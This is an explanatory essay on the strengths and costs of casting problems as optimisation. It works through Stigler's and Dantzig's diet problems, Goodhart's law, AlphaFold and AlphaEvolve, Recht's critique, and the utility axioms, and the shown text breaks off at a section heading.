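# The costs of casting problems as optimisation of a specified objective

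## What an optimisation problem consists of

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best option in a set, where "best" means the highest or lowest value of a stated quantity. Investors use it to divide money among assets, engineers to set the control surfaces of aircraft, and statisticians to fit models to data. Training a neural network is also optimisation.

Few situations arise in that form. Someone has to decide what counts as an option, which options to rule out, and what quantity to score the rest by. Restating a problem this way is called casting it as optimisation, and it lets people apply a large body of theory and software. But the restated problem can differ from the original, and researchers in several fields disagree about how serious the resulting drawbacks are and when another method would work better.

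The diet problem, which is to find the cheapest nutritionally adequate diet, has been the standard teaching example since the 1940s. It is small enough to follow by hand, and its history includes a clear success and a comic failure.

### The parts

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a university course on the subject, build a problem from three elements. The decision variables are the numbers to choose, written together as x. The constraints are conditions that x must meet. The objective is a function f that gives each x a score. All the options that meet the constraints make up the feasible set, M, and the standard form of the problem is then:

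maximise f(x) over x in M

An optimum is an x in M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M. Carissimo and Korecki (2023) use this definition in *Limits of Optimization* and add that M is a model of some situation and that a user chose f, which are easy to miss in the notation. Minimising needs no separate theory because minimising f is the same as maximising −f. For example, the cheapest diet is the one that maximises the negative of cost.

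*Optimized Diet*, a textbook example, illustrates the parts of an optimisation problem. A snack bar must add vegetables to its dishes to satisfy a nutrition inspector, and its owner wants to spend as little as possible.

| | Carrot | White cabbage | Pickled cucumber | Required per dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A (mg/kg) | 35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 mg |
| Vitamin C (mg/kg) | 60 | 300 | 10 | 15 mg |
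| Fibre (g/kg) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 g |
| Price (€/kg) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.15 | |

The decision variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the kilograms of carrot, cabbage and cucumber in each dish. The objective to minimise is the price, 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.15x₃. Each nutrient has one constraint; for fibre it is 30x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃ ≥ 4. Three more constraints forbid negative amounts, which could otherwise lower the calculated price. Every expression is a weighted sum of the variables, so this is a linear program, the simplest large family of optimisation problems.

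The optimal dish costs 7 cents and consists of 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber. It is mostly cucumber because, at the prices in the table, a euro buys about 67 g of fibre as pickled cucumber but only 40 g as carrot or cabbage. The cucumbers are cheap because they are old stock from the cellar that the owner could hardly sell. Carrot and cabbage are included only to meet the vitamin requirements. The textbook acknowledges that the dish would probably fail the next inspection, and proposes a further constraint on the amount of cucumber.

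Suppose the owner caps cucumber at 100 g. The lowest price rises to 9 cents, and the optimum is no longer unique, because a gram of fibre costs the same from carrot as from cabbage and many mixtures of the two tie. A new constraint can only remove options, so it can't improve the best score. Constraints can also remove every option: if the inspector limited the vegetables to 100 g in total, the feasible set would be empty, since even 100 g of carrot, the most fibrous of the three, has only 3 g of fibre.

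### Stigler's diet

The economist George Stigler posed the full-sized version. Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, asked for the lowest cost at which a moderately active man could obtain the amounts of nine nutrients that experts then accepted as adequate, choosing among 77 foods. With xⱼ for the quantity of food j, cⱼ for its price, aᵢⱼ for the amount of nutrient i in a unit of it, and bᵢ for the requirement, the problem is:

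minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i, and xⱼ ≥ 0 for each food j

Stigler had no general procedure for such problems, and Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* reproduces a passage in which he regrets this. He used a heuristic, a shortcut that tends to find good answers but doesn't guarantee the best one. He eliminated 62 foods that the remaining 15 outdid, then adjusted quantities by trial and error until he reached a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. He claimed only that nobody could reduce the cost by much, not that the diet was the cheapest possible.

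Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving from one corner of the feasible set to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), Dantzig recalls that Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the method on Stigler's data in the autumn of 1947. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators needed about 120 man-days. The optimal diet cost $39.69, which was 24 cents, or 0.6%, less than Stigler's diet. By 1953 an IBM 701 computer could find and print the solution in 12 minutes, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000).

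The clerks' work mostly added certainty and hardly changed the menu. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists wheat flour, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans in both Stigler's diet and the optimal one, which has beef liver in place of his evaporated milk. The list is short because a linear program that has an optimum always has one at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of foods in use cannot exceed the number of nutrient requirements. When Bassi (1976) repeated the exercise with 16 requirements instead of nine, the cheapest diet still needed only seven foods. To get a more varied diet, one would have to add variety as a constraint or as part of the objective.

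The optimum is also only as reliable as the numbers in the table. Stigler worried about what counts as an "apple", and Dantzig repeats his figures, which show vitamin C ranging from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 g depending on the variety. Prices matter as much. Collins notes in *The Stigler diet* that at 1945 prices, pancake flour and pork liver replace the evaporated milk and the beans.

### Three uses of the same mathematics

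Stigler's calculation selects an action, in the form of a shopping list. Boyd and Vandenberghe also describe two other uses of optimisation, in which x stands for something other than an action and a poor result means something different.

One is fitting a model to data. Here x is a set of parameters, and the objective measures how badly the model's predictions miss the observations, often with a penalty for complexity. Least squares is the classic case. Suppose a dieter has lost 2, 3 and 5 pounds in total after one, two and three weeks, and wants the straight line, loss = p + q × weeks, that best summarises the record. Least squares chooses p and q to minimise the sum of the squared misses:

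(p + q − 2)² + (p + 2q − 3)² + (p + 3q − 5)²

The answer is q = 1.5 pounds a week and p = ⅓, but squaring the misses is a choice. Minimising the sum of the misses, ignoring their signs, gives the same slope but p = ½, a line that passes exactly through the first and third points and leaves the whole error on the second. Being optimal does not make either line the true one. The dieter cares about next week's weight rather than the sum of squares, and a fitted model is usually tested by how well it predicts observations that were not used to fit it.

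The remaining use is to describe a person, an organism or a physical system by modelling it as if it were solving an optimisation problem, and deriving its behaviour from the solution. Boyd and Vandenberghe list individuals who maximise expected utility, organisms that maximise reproductive success, and electric currents that minimise power. They call all but the last very crude, but add that such models often work very well. The diet problem can also be used this way. The economist Herbert Simon used it to illustrate what he called substantive rationality, in which the environment alone determines what a rational person does once the goal and the constraints are given. Prices and the composition of foods would then be enough to predict what a rational shopper buys.

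That prediction is wrong about most shoppers. Tufts University's course site *Food Economics* points out that people mostly guess at what their food contains and pursue convenience, cultural significance and environmental aims alongside cost. This doesn't undermine Stigler's calculation, because he was working out what adequate nutrients could cost, and that figure doesn't depend on whether anybody eats that way.

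### The goal and the objective

The most important distinction in arguments about optimisation is between the goal, which is what the people concerned want, and the objective, which is the function that scores the options. Dantzig encountered the gap between them as a planner for the US Air Force, when he was given a goal that could not be used to score options such as flight schedules. In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, he recalled that officers told him the goal was to win the war, but that he could find no direct relationship between that statement and the actions meant to serve it.

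When nobody can compute the goal, planners usually substitute a proxy that they can measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of step counts for health and test scores for education, and describes several ways in which a proxy can differ from the goal. It may leave out some of the features that matter. It may include them all but weigh them too simply, for instance by adding up two quantities whose relative importance nobody knows. Or it may measure something else that people expect to rise and fall with the goal. Neth also grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure.

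Stigler's objective was hardly a proxy, since he minimised dollars to answer a question about dollars. The problem was well posed for that narrow question, and the 1947 computation settled it, given the data. He was explicit about what he had left out, and wrote that nobody recommended his diets for anyone. *What would Stigler say about the cost of a healthy diet in Boston?* (U.S. Food Policy, 2005) quotes his objection that dieticians' standards of palatability, variety and prestige were personal judgements with no place in a scientific budget, and his request that they report the physical and cultural parts of a diet separately.

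Huiberts (2026), in *Applications of Stigler's Diet Problem*, traces Stigler's calculation into American prisons, where from 1971 an operations researcher worked with Pennsylvania's corrections department to feed prisoners adequately at minimum cost. A later report on prison food dated a serious decline in quality to the 1970s and partly blamed rigid central planning that supplied the required nutrients and nothing more; 94% of the prisoners who answered its questionnaire said they could not eat enough to feel full. Huiberts also discusses Israeli defence ministry documents on the blockade of Gaza, which derive a number of food trucks from a minimal subsistence basket, though only indirect signs suggest that a linear program produced the figures. Huiberts contrasts such uses with the position of the United Nations committee that interprets the right to adequate food, which rejected equating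 that right with a minimum package of nutrients. Huiberts argues for a link between Stigler's method and the state of prison kitchens but does not measure the effect. Still, the argument identifies how a sound answer becomes a bad policy when an administrator takes the least that nutrients can cost as the amount that food should cost.

Taste can enter the problem as a constraint or as the objective. Locks (1980) kept cost as the objective and added constraints for palatability. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* instead maximised food preference, with the budget as a constraint. Both arrangements are mathematically valid. A constraint sets a level that must be reached and gives no credit for exceeding it, whereas any improvement in the objective counts, however good the result already is.

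### Dantzig puts himself on a diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, when his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to plan his meals with a linear program. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, because people in their profession solved models for others to follow.

He made weight loss a constraint of fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Cost did not interest him, so he needed another objective, and since the trouble with diets is hunger, he chose to maximise the feeling of being full. No table lists how full each food makes people feel, so as a proxy he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. He punched data on more than 500 foods into cards and ran them through RAND's IBM 701.

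The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source had treated vinegar as a weak acid and wrongly listed its water content as zero, so its entire weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it instead of correcting the figure.

The next day's solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor answered that most people had the sense not to eat too much of it. Nobody had needed to write down a limit while people were choosing the food. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and he says that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began there.

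The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife Anne doubted that he would reach the hospital alive if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With that limit added as a constraint, the new menu was almost the same, but had two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran.

By the fourth menu, the problem seems to lie in the objective itself more than in missing upper bounds. Dry weight is a poor measure of how full a person feels. Salt is nearly all dry weight and molasses is largely sugar, and neither makes a meal. Each patch removed options from the feasible set but left the objective unchanged, so the computer again picked a food whose score overstated its value as a meal. Bounds on enough of the 500 foods might eventually have produced an edible menu, but Dantzig and his wife would have supplied most of the judgement behind it. This is a small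 example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once it is used as a target.

The story is weak evidence, since Dantzig published it almost four decades after the event and told it to amuse. *Optimized Diet* puts the vinegar at several litres a day and says only that the story's truth is "not entirely out of the question". The textbook concludes that the difficulty in problems of this kind lies in the modelling and not in the mathematics. The sequence of menus supports that conclusion even if the quantities were exaggerated, because the simplex method returned a correct optimum every time.

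The computing was still useful, because Anne had been studying the menus as they came in and had found some good ideas in them. She put him on her diet, and he lost 22 pounds.

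## The argument for casting problems as optimisation

The diet problem also shows the benefit of writing a problem in standard form. Work that occupied a team of clerks in 1947 took a computer minutes six years later, and nobody had to rework Stigler's formulation. Dantzig's method was general, so faster computers made every linear program faster to solve, including the diet problem.

Supporters of optimisation generalise from cases like this. Their argument has three premises, and each has its critics:

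1. *A problem offers options and a standard by which some are better than others.* Philosophers who believe in incommensurable options deny that such a standard always exists, and pluralists point out that different people bring different standards. Other critics object that in open-ended research the hard part is finding out what the problem is.
2. *Someone can write that standard down as an objective.* Critics doubt that a single number can express every goal, a claim known in reinforcement learning as the reward hypothesis. They also argue that any model of a situation leaves out things that matter.
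3. *General optimisers find better-scoring options as computing power and data grow.* Advocates of satisficing reply that searching has costs of its own, so it can be wiser to stop at an option that is good enough.

If all three premises hold, a problem cast as optimisation benefits from every improvement in optimisers, even if nobody works on that problem in particular. Even if the premises are nearly true, this conclusion may be false because of Goodhart's law. When the objective only approximates the goal, a stronger optimiser may find options that score higher but are worse, in which case the improvements would do harm.

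### Hassabis's three conditions

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he described his company's systems as optimisation programs: people give them a goal, such as winning a game or making a drug effective, and the programs work out their own path through the possibilities. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, listed what makes a problem suitable for this treatment:

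- a massive combinatorial search space
- a clear objective function to optimise against
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

A search space is combinatorial when each option combines many small choices, so that the number of options multiplies with every choice added. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Size matters because a stronger optimiser helps only when there are better options left to find. A better computer could not make Stigler's diet any cheaper, because the clerks had already found the optimum for his data. The objective determines which changes count as improvements, and data or a simulator lets the machine estimate an option's score without trying it in the world. Go also meets these other two conditions, because its rules determine who has won and let a computer play against itself.

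Hassabis concluded that many problems fit this approach. Google Cloud makes a similar claim in advertising one of DeepMind's systems, and cites valuable optimisation problems such as delays in data centres, the stability of proteins and delivery routes.

Supporters can also defend reshaping a problem so that optimisation can be applied to it. In Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, the writer Dan Davies challenges the proverb that everything looks like a nail to someone whose only tool is a hammer. If hammers are new and nails are cheap, he argues, it is sensible to look for problems that hammering would improve, and to redesign other problems so that hammering would improve them too. His main example is the computer chip. Engineers used optimisation to design faster chips, which then ran more demanding optimisation. Davies can see why this loop leads some people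 to expect AI to solve its own remaining problems, though he does not share the expectation.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a specific three-dimensional shape to function. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years. Hassabis cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to check one by one. DeepMind had data on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

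One candidate for the objective was the protein's free energy. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, so a computer could in principle search for that shape. But according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), simulating the physics proved intractable even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold is instead trained to minimise the error of its predictions on known structures. This is the model-fitting use of optimisation, as in the least-squares example. The optimiser searches over settings of a neural network, and the trained network then predicts a shape directly.

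AlphaFold's input is the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. *Starting at Go* explains that the related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen.

The main measure of error during training is the frame-aligned point error. Each amino acid has a position and an orientation, which together make up its frame. The procedure lays the predicted structure over the true one so that one frame matches, measures how far each atom is from where it should be, and repeats this for every frame:

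error = average over frames k and atoms i of min(dᵢₖ, cap)

Here dᵢₖ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i when the two structures are aligned on frame k. The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test held every two years. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished, and research groups have three weeks to return predictions. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, and Hassabis says experimenters needed an average error below 1 ångström. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Because outsiders set the test and kept the answers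 secret, the result is strong evidence that minimising the training error had also produced what biologists wanted.

Even here, the accuracy scores missed some things that mattered. While assembling a structure, the network often broke the geometry of the bonds between neighbouring amino acids, so the team added a penalty for this late in training and a final correction step. The correction removed the violations without improving the accuracy scores. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, gives another example in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*. A biologist who followed one wrong prediction could waste a year or two and never trust the system again. He attributes AlphaFold's wide use partly to its estimates of how reliable each prediction is.

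### How AlphaEvolve works

DeepMind designed AlphaFold for a single problem. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is closer to the general optimiser that the argument depends on, because users can apply it to a new problem by writing a new evaluator. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the method.

The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also supplies the evaluator, a program that runs a proposed solution and returns one or more scores. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible network of points and lines with a certain property. The evaluator runs the proposed code to generate a network, checks that it has the property and returns its size. The system then repeats five steps:

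1. It draws a program from a database, along with several others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has provided.
3. A large language model (LLM) proposes an edit, in the form of lines to remove and lines to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
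5. The database stores promising programs with their scores.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database balances score against diversity in features such as length and complexity when choosing which programs to keep. A search that kept only the best program so far could get stuck if no small edit improved it. DeepMind also tested a version without evolution, which gave the LLM the same starting program every time, and this version did markedly worse.

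The evaluator is essential because LLMs often propose code that looks plausible but is wrong. It lets the system discard thousands of bad proposals without anyone reading them. Kohli welcomes an LLM's hallucinations here, since a few of them are new ideas and the evaluator can pick them out. A faulty evaluator would be a serious weakness, since a program could raise its score by exploiting the fault.

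### What AlphaEvolve found

| Problem | What the search tried to improve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | Number of multiplications | 48, down from 49 |
| Fitting equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | Number of spheres that touch it | 593, up from 592 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Use of computing capacity | 0.7% of total capacity recovered |
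| Dividing up matrix calculations used to train Google's Gemini models | Running time | 23% faster on average |
| Running FlashAttention, a core part of many language models | Running time | 32% faster |

DeepMind also tried more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%.

The data-centre result is the easiest to follow in detail. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, so the idle capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a formula that ranks the machines available for each job. If u is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and v is the share of its free memory, then:

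priority = −(u + v + u/v + v/u)

The last two terms add up to 2 when u and v are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use the same share of each resource. The priority is −2.4 if the job would take 20% of each, but falls to −4.75 if it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 40% of the memory.

The evaluator scored candidate formulas in a simulator, using records of past workloads. The team then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured the saving again after deploying it across the company. These checks are good evidence that the simulated score tracked the goal. The engineers also preferred the formula to a neural network because they could read and debug it.

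The significance of the mathematical results is less clear. The matrix method matters because programmers can apply it repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. The number of operations for an n × n matrix then grows roughly as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that the new method involves complex numbers, and that multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications. The count for matrices of real numbers would therefore lie between 50 and 144. In the same month, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the basis for this objection by converting the method into one that uses only rational coefficients. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*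 (2026) has since improved its accuracy. An objective that counts multiplications does not measure either improvement.

Davis, who says he is no mathematician, also doubts the value of the extra sphere. The known upper limit in 11 dimensions is 868, so 593 hardly narrows the gap. Two earlier papers reached 592 through a study of symmetry and better optimisation methods, and he expects such work to be more fruitful. The evaluator counts spheres and doesn't measure whether an arrangement teaches anyone anything, though sometimes one does. Kohli recalls that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg examined a program from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, and found symmetries in the problem that nobody had noticed.

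### Do better optimisers help, and at what cost?

FunSearch also provides evidence on the premise that general optimisers improve as their components do. It gained nothing from larger LLMs and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve does better with stronger LLMs and needs only thousands. The premise therefore seems to hold for AlphaEvolve, but a method may need redesigning before it can benefit from more computing power.

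Other groups have built on the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. In 2026, researchers applied AlphaEvolve itself to homomorphic encryption, which lets computers work on data without decrypting it. *CVEvolve* (2026) is about discovering algorithms for processing scientific data. It cites a related system for writing scientific software, which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year.

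The published results do not show how much effort it takes to set up such a search. Davis complained that DeepMind had not reported how many hours people spent on each problem, how many configurations they tried or how much computing they used. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) partly answers him by reporting that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and ways of rewarding progress that would lead it to valid solutions. Like Dantzig with his bouillon cubes, they learned what they had failed to specify by examining the results. Under the argument, a problem gains from better optimisers once somebody has cast it as optimisation, but casting it that way can take most of the work.

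DeepMind's researchers concede further limits. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, since only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. Kohli's test is whether the user trusts the evaluator. If a simulation describes reality imperfectly, someone has to check the result in the real world. He also doubts that a program can score elegance or simplicity, since both depend on the person looking. He says AlphaFold removed one of a series of obstacles in drug development. A company still has to test for toxicity and run three phases of clinical trials.

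### The argument from openness

A written objective also lets other people read it, check it and dispute it, an advantage that doesn't depend on faster computers. Because Stigler listed his requirements, later researchers could change them and calculate how each change affected the menu. A cook who plans meals by experience also trades cost against taste, but nobody can look up how much more the cook will spend for better taste.

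Davies replies that once people have agreed on a measure of success, anything other than the optimiser's answer is suboptimal by definition, so the real decision is what to measure. He thinks that choice offers a good opportunity to bias the result without leaving a trace. People also tend to measure whatever is convenient. His reply weakens the argument from openness but does not defeat it, since anyone who reads Stigler's problem can still see that it minimises cost and ignores taste. But a formula does not record which alternatives its author rejected or why, and critics also need those reasons to dispute the choice.

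### Recht's tests

Benjamin Recht, who works on optimisation and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *The Irrational Decision* (2026) about where such methods belong. Kun (2026), a programmer who reviewed the book, summarises its tests for whether a problem suits a mathematical solution:

- The measure of success must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time.
- The people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes, even if it doesn't capture everything.
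- Someone must be able to express the problem as optimisation.

Recht would leave other problems to moral values and to expertise that nobody has formalised. He also wants people to keep the power to change rules that no longer serve them.

Hassabis and Recht both require a clear objective. Hassabis's other conditions concern whether an optimiser will find anything useful, while Recht also asks whether the objective will last and whether the people concerned accept it. Minimum-cost prison food shows why acceptance needs a separate test. Cost and nutrients are easy to measure, but prisoners who are still hungry after a meal have good reason to reject the objective.

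Recht does not oppose optimisation in general. BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, an interview about the book, gives microchips and logistics as examples of success and diets as an example of failure. In a passage that the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, Recht argues that engineers could optimise chips because they had sealed them off and controlled everything inside, whereas societies contain people. He also says it is unclear what optimisation gives people when they can't agree on a cost function.

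He also argues that if researchers can measure what makes people better than machines at a task, they can build a machine that does better still. If they can't define the actions, outcomes and measurements, they can't automate the task or run a fair comparison. Tests of people against machines therefore mostly use tasks that suit machines. AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve also worked on problems that suit machines. Their results show what optimisation can do when a problem meets Hassabis's conditions, but they are poor evidence for his claim that many problems do.

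Kyunghyun Cho (2026), a machine-learning researcher who praises the book, adds that most objectives in his field are averages over many cases. A decision that is optimal on average may be wrong for a particular patient, and Cho thinks people overlook this when they call such decisions rational.

### Kun's objections

Kun largely agrees with Recht's main argument but has several objections. One is that a problem can pass the tests and still be hard to solve by optimisation. Kun works on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. A compiler's output must be correct, and engineers can measure its speed, memory use and power consumption. Yet compilers mostly rely on heuristics, working through a series of passes that each improve one aspect, rather than searching for the best translation of a whole program. Programmers won't wait long for a compiler to finish,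 so there is little time to search.

AlphaEvolve's work on FlashAttention suggests a limit to this objection. DeepMind searched for improvements to code that a compiler had already optimised, and made it 32% faster. The search was worthwhile because Google runs that code on an enormous scale, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Most programs would not gain enough to justify such effort, so having a clear objective isn't enough reason to search for the optimum.

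Kun mainly objects that computers play little part in the failures Recht describes. Most are policy decisions, such as rules about clinical trials and school closures, that officials could have made with pencil and paper. The successes don't always depend on computers either. The scheme that matches American medical graduates with hospitals, which Recht admires, relied for decades on a day of hectic telephone calls. If Kun is right, much of the harm comes from committing to a formal rule or measure, however people then apply it, and slower computers would not have prevented it. Kun also regrets that Recht says so little about automated systems that do affect people's lives, such as those that predict which offenders will reoffend.

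Finally, Kun finds Recht's alternative underdeveloped. Recht maintains that formal methods miss some ways of knowing, but Kun complains that Recht never explains what they are or gives enough examples of their use.

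## Whether every goal can be written as one number to maximise

The second premise of the argument for optimisation is that someone can write down, as an objective, the standard for judging which options are better. This is always possible in a trivial sense. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) points out that whatever happens maximises the function that assigns it 1 and every other possibility 0. In this sense, a shopper who fills her basket at random optimises as successfully as the clerks who solved Stigler's diet problem.

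An objective that gives the top score of 1 to whatever someone chooses can't guide the choice. A shopper deciding between carrots and cabbage would need to know which scores 1, and that isn't settled until she buys one. She also could never make a mistake, because whatever she bought would get the top score.

A useful objective has to score the options before anyone chooses, using features that people can observe or predict. Its scores have to match the goal's ranking of all the options, including those nobody ends up choosing, because a search compares many options before selecting one. Since most choices have uncertain results, averaging the scores over the possible outcomes should also give the right ranking. Some goals have no objective that meets all these requirements.

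### From a ranking to a number

If a person can rank a finite list of options, we can score each option by how many others she prefers it to. This works as long as she can compare any two options and her preferences aren't circular. But the scores record only the order, so we can't tell from them whether she would rather have her second choice for certain or toss a coin between her first and her third.

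In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences among gambles do determine a more informative set of numbers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four conditions, or axioms, with choices among fruit and chocolate. For any gambles A, B and C:

- *Completeness:* the person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
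- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence:* if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This holds however the coin is weighted.
- *Continuity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

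The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probabilities:

expected utility = p₁u(outcome 1) + p₂u(outcome 2) + …

Finding the numbers is simple in principle. Suppose she likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. We set u(apple) = 1 and u(chocolate) = 0, and ask her what chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, would be exactly as good as a banana. If she answers 70%, then u(banana) = 0.7. So she prefers a banana to an even chance of apple or chocolate, which is worth only 0.5. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for a temperature scale, but once they are fixed, her preferences determine all the other numbers.

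People break these axioms. Kloumann and Tygert describe an applicant who compares universities on several criteria and prefers whichever wins on most of them. If her ranking is Princeton, Stanford, Yale for teaching; Stanford, Yale, Princeton for location; and Yale, Princeton, Stanford for cost, then she prefers Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale, and Yale to Princeton. No set of scores can match these preferences, because Princeton would have to score higher than itself. The usual defence of transitivity is that she would pay a small fee for each swap to a university she preferred, and after three swaps would have her original university and less money.

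Independence is harder to defend. Kloumann and Tygert update a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 billion for certain | 89% chance of $1 billion, 10% chance of $2 billion, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 billion, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2 billion, otherwise nothing |

Almost everyone reportedly takes the certain $1 billion in the first choice and the chance of $2 billion in the second. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the utilities of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion, the first preference requires 0.11v₁ to be greater than 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀, and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities satisfy both.

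Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind that people's behaviour is distinct from their goals. A person who makes both choices may decide, once shown the arithmetic, that one was a mistake. Or she may stand by both, because ending up with nothing after turning down a certain billion would be worse than simply ending up with nothing. If those are two different outcomes, they can have different utilities, which removes the contradiction.

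Even ordinary choices can give us reason to describe outcomes this fully. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences can depend on how a choice comes about and on who makes it. For example, a guest may accept the last slice of cake from the host but refuse to take it herself. An objective can capture this difference only if it scores how she got the slice as well as the slice itself. But if outcomes are described in enough detail, an objective can be made to fit any behaviour. If every occasion counts as a new kind of outcome, we can infer nothing from the objective about the next occasion, and it is as useless as the trivial one.

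### When one good has strict priority

Suppose a road planner always prefers the safer of two plans, whatever the cost, and compares costs only when they are equally safe. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent such a ranking if safety and cost both vary continuously.

To see why, let safety and savings each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that a suitable score existed.

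1. At any level of safety, the plan with savings of 1 must score higher than the plan with savings of 0. The scores at that level therefore span an interval.
2. Any plan at a higher level of safety must beat every plan at a lower one, so the intervals for different levels can't overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, that is, a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each level of safety would have a fraction of its own.
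4. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

A planner who gives safety strict priority over savings can still combine them into one score if both are rounded. If she measures safety in whole steps and savings in whole pounds up to a million, she can multiply the number of safety steps by 1,000,001 and add the savings. One extra step then outweighs any possible saving. But this method can fail when outcomes are uncertain. If she maximises the average score, she will accept a one-in-two-million chance of losing a step of safety to save one pound, because the expected loss is only about half a point and the pound adds a full point. A planner who gives expected safety strict priority would refuse.

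Strict priority violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of losing safety is small enough for a saving to justify it. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained a utility with several dimensions instead of one. A computer can handle strict priority by finding the safest plans first and then the cheapest among them, but it is unclear how many people want it. The planner would have to spend her whole budget on the slightest gain in safety. With exact measurements, two plans would hardly ever tie on safety, so cost would almost never affect her choice.

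### Being representable and choosing by maximising

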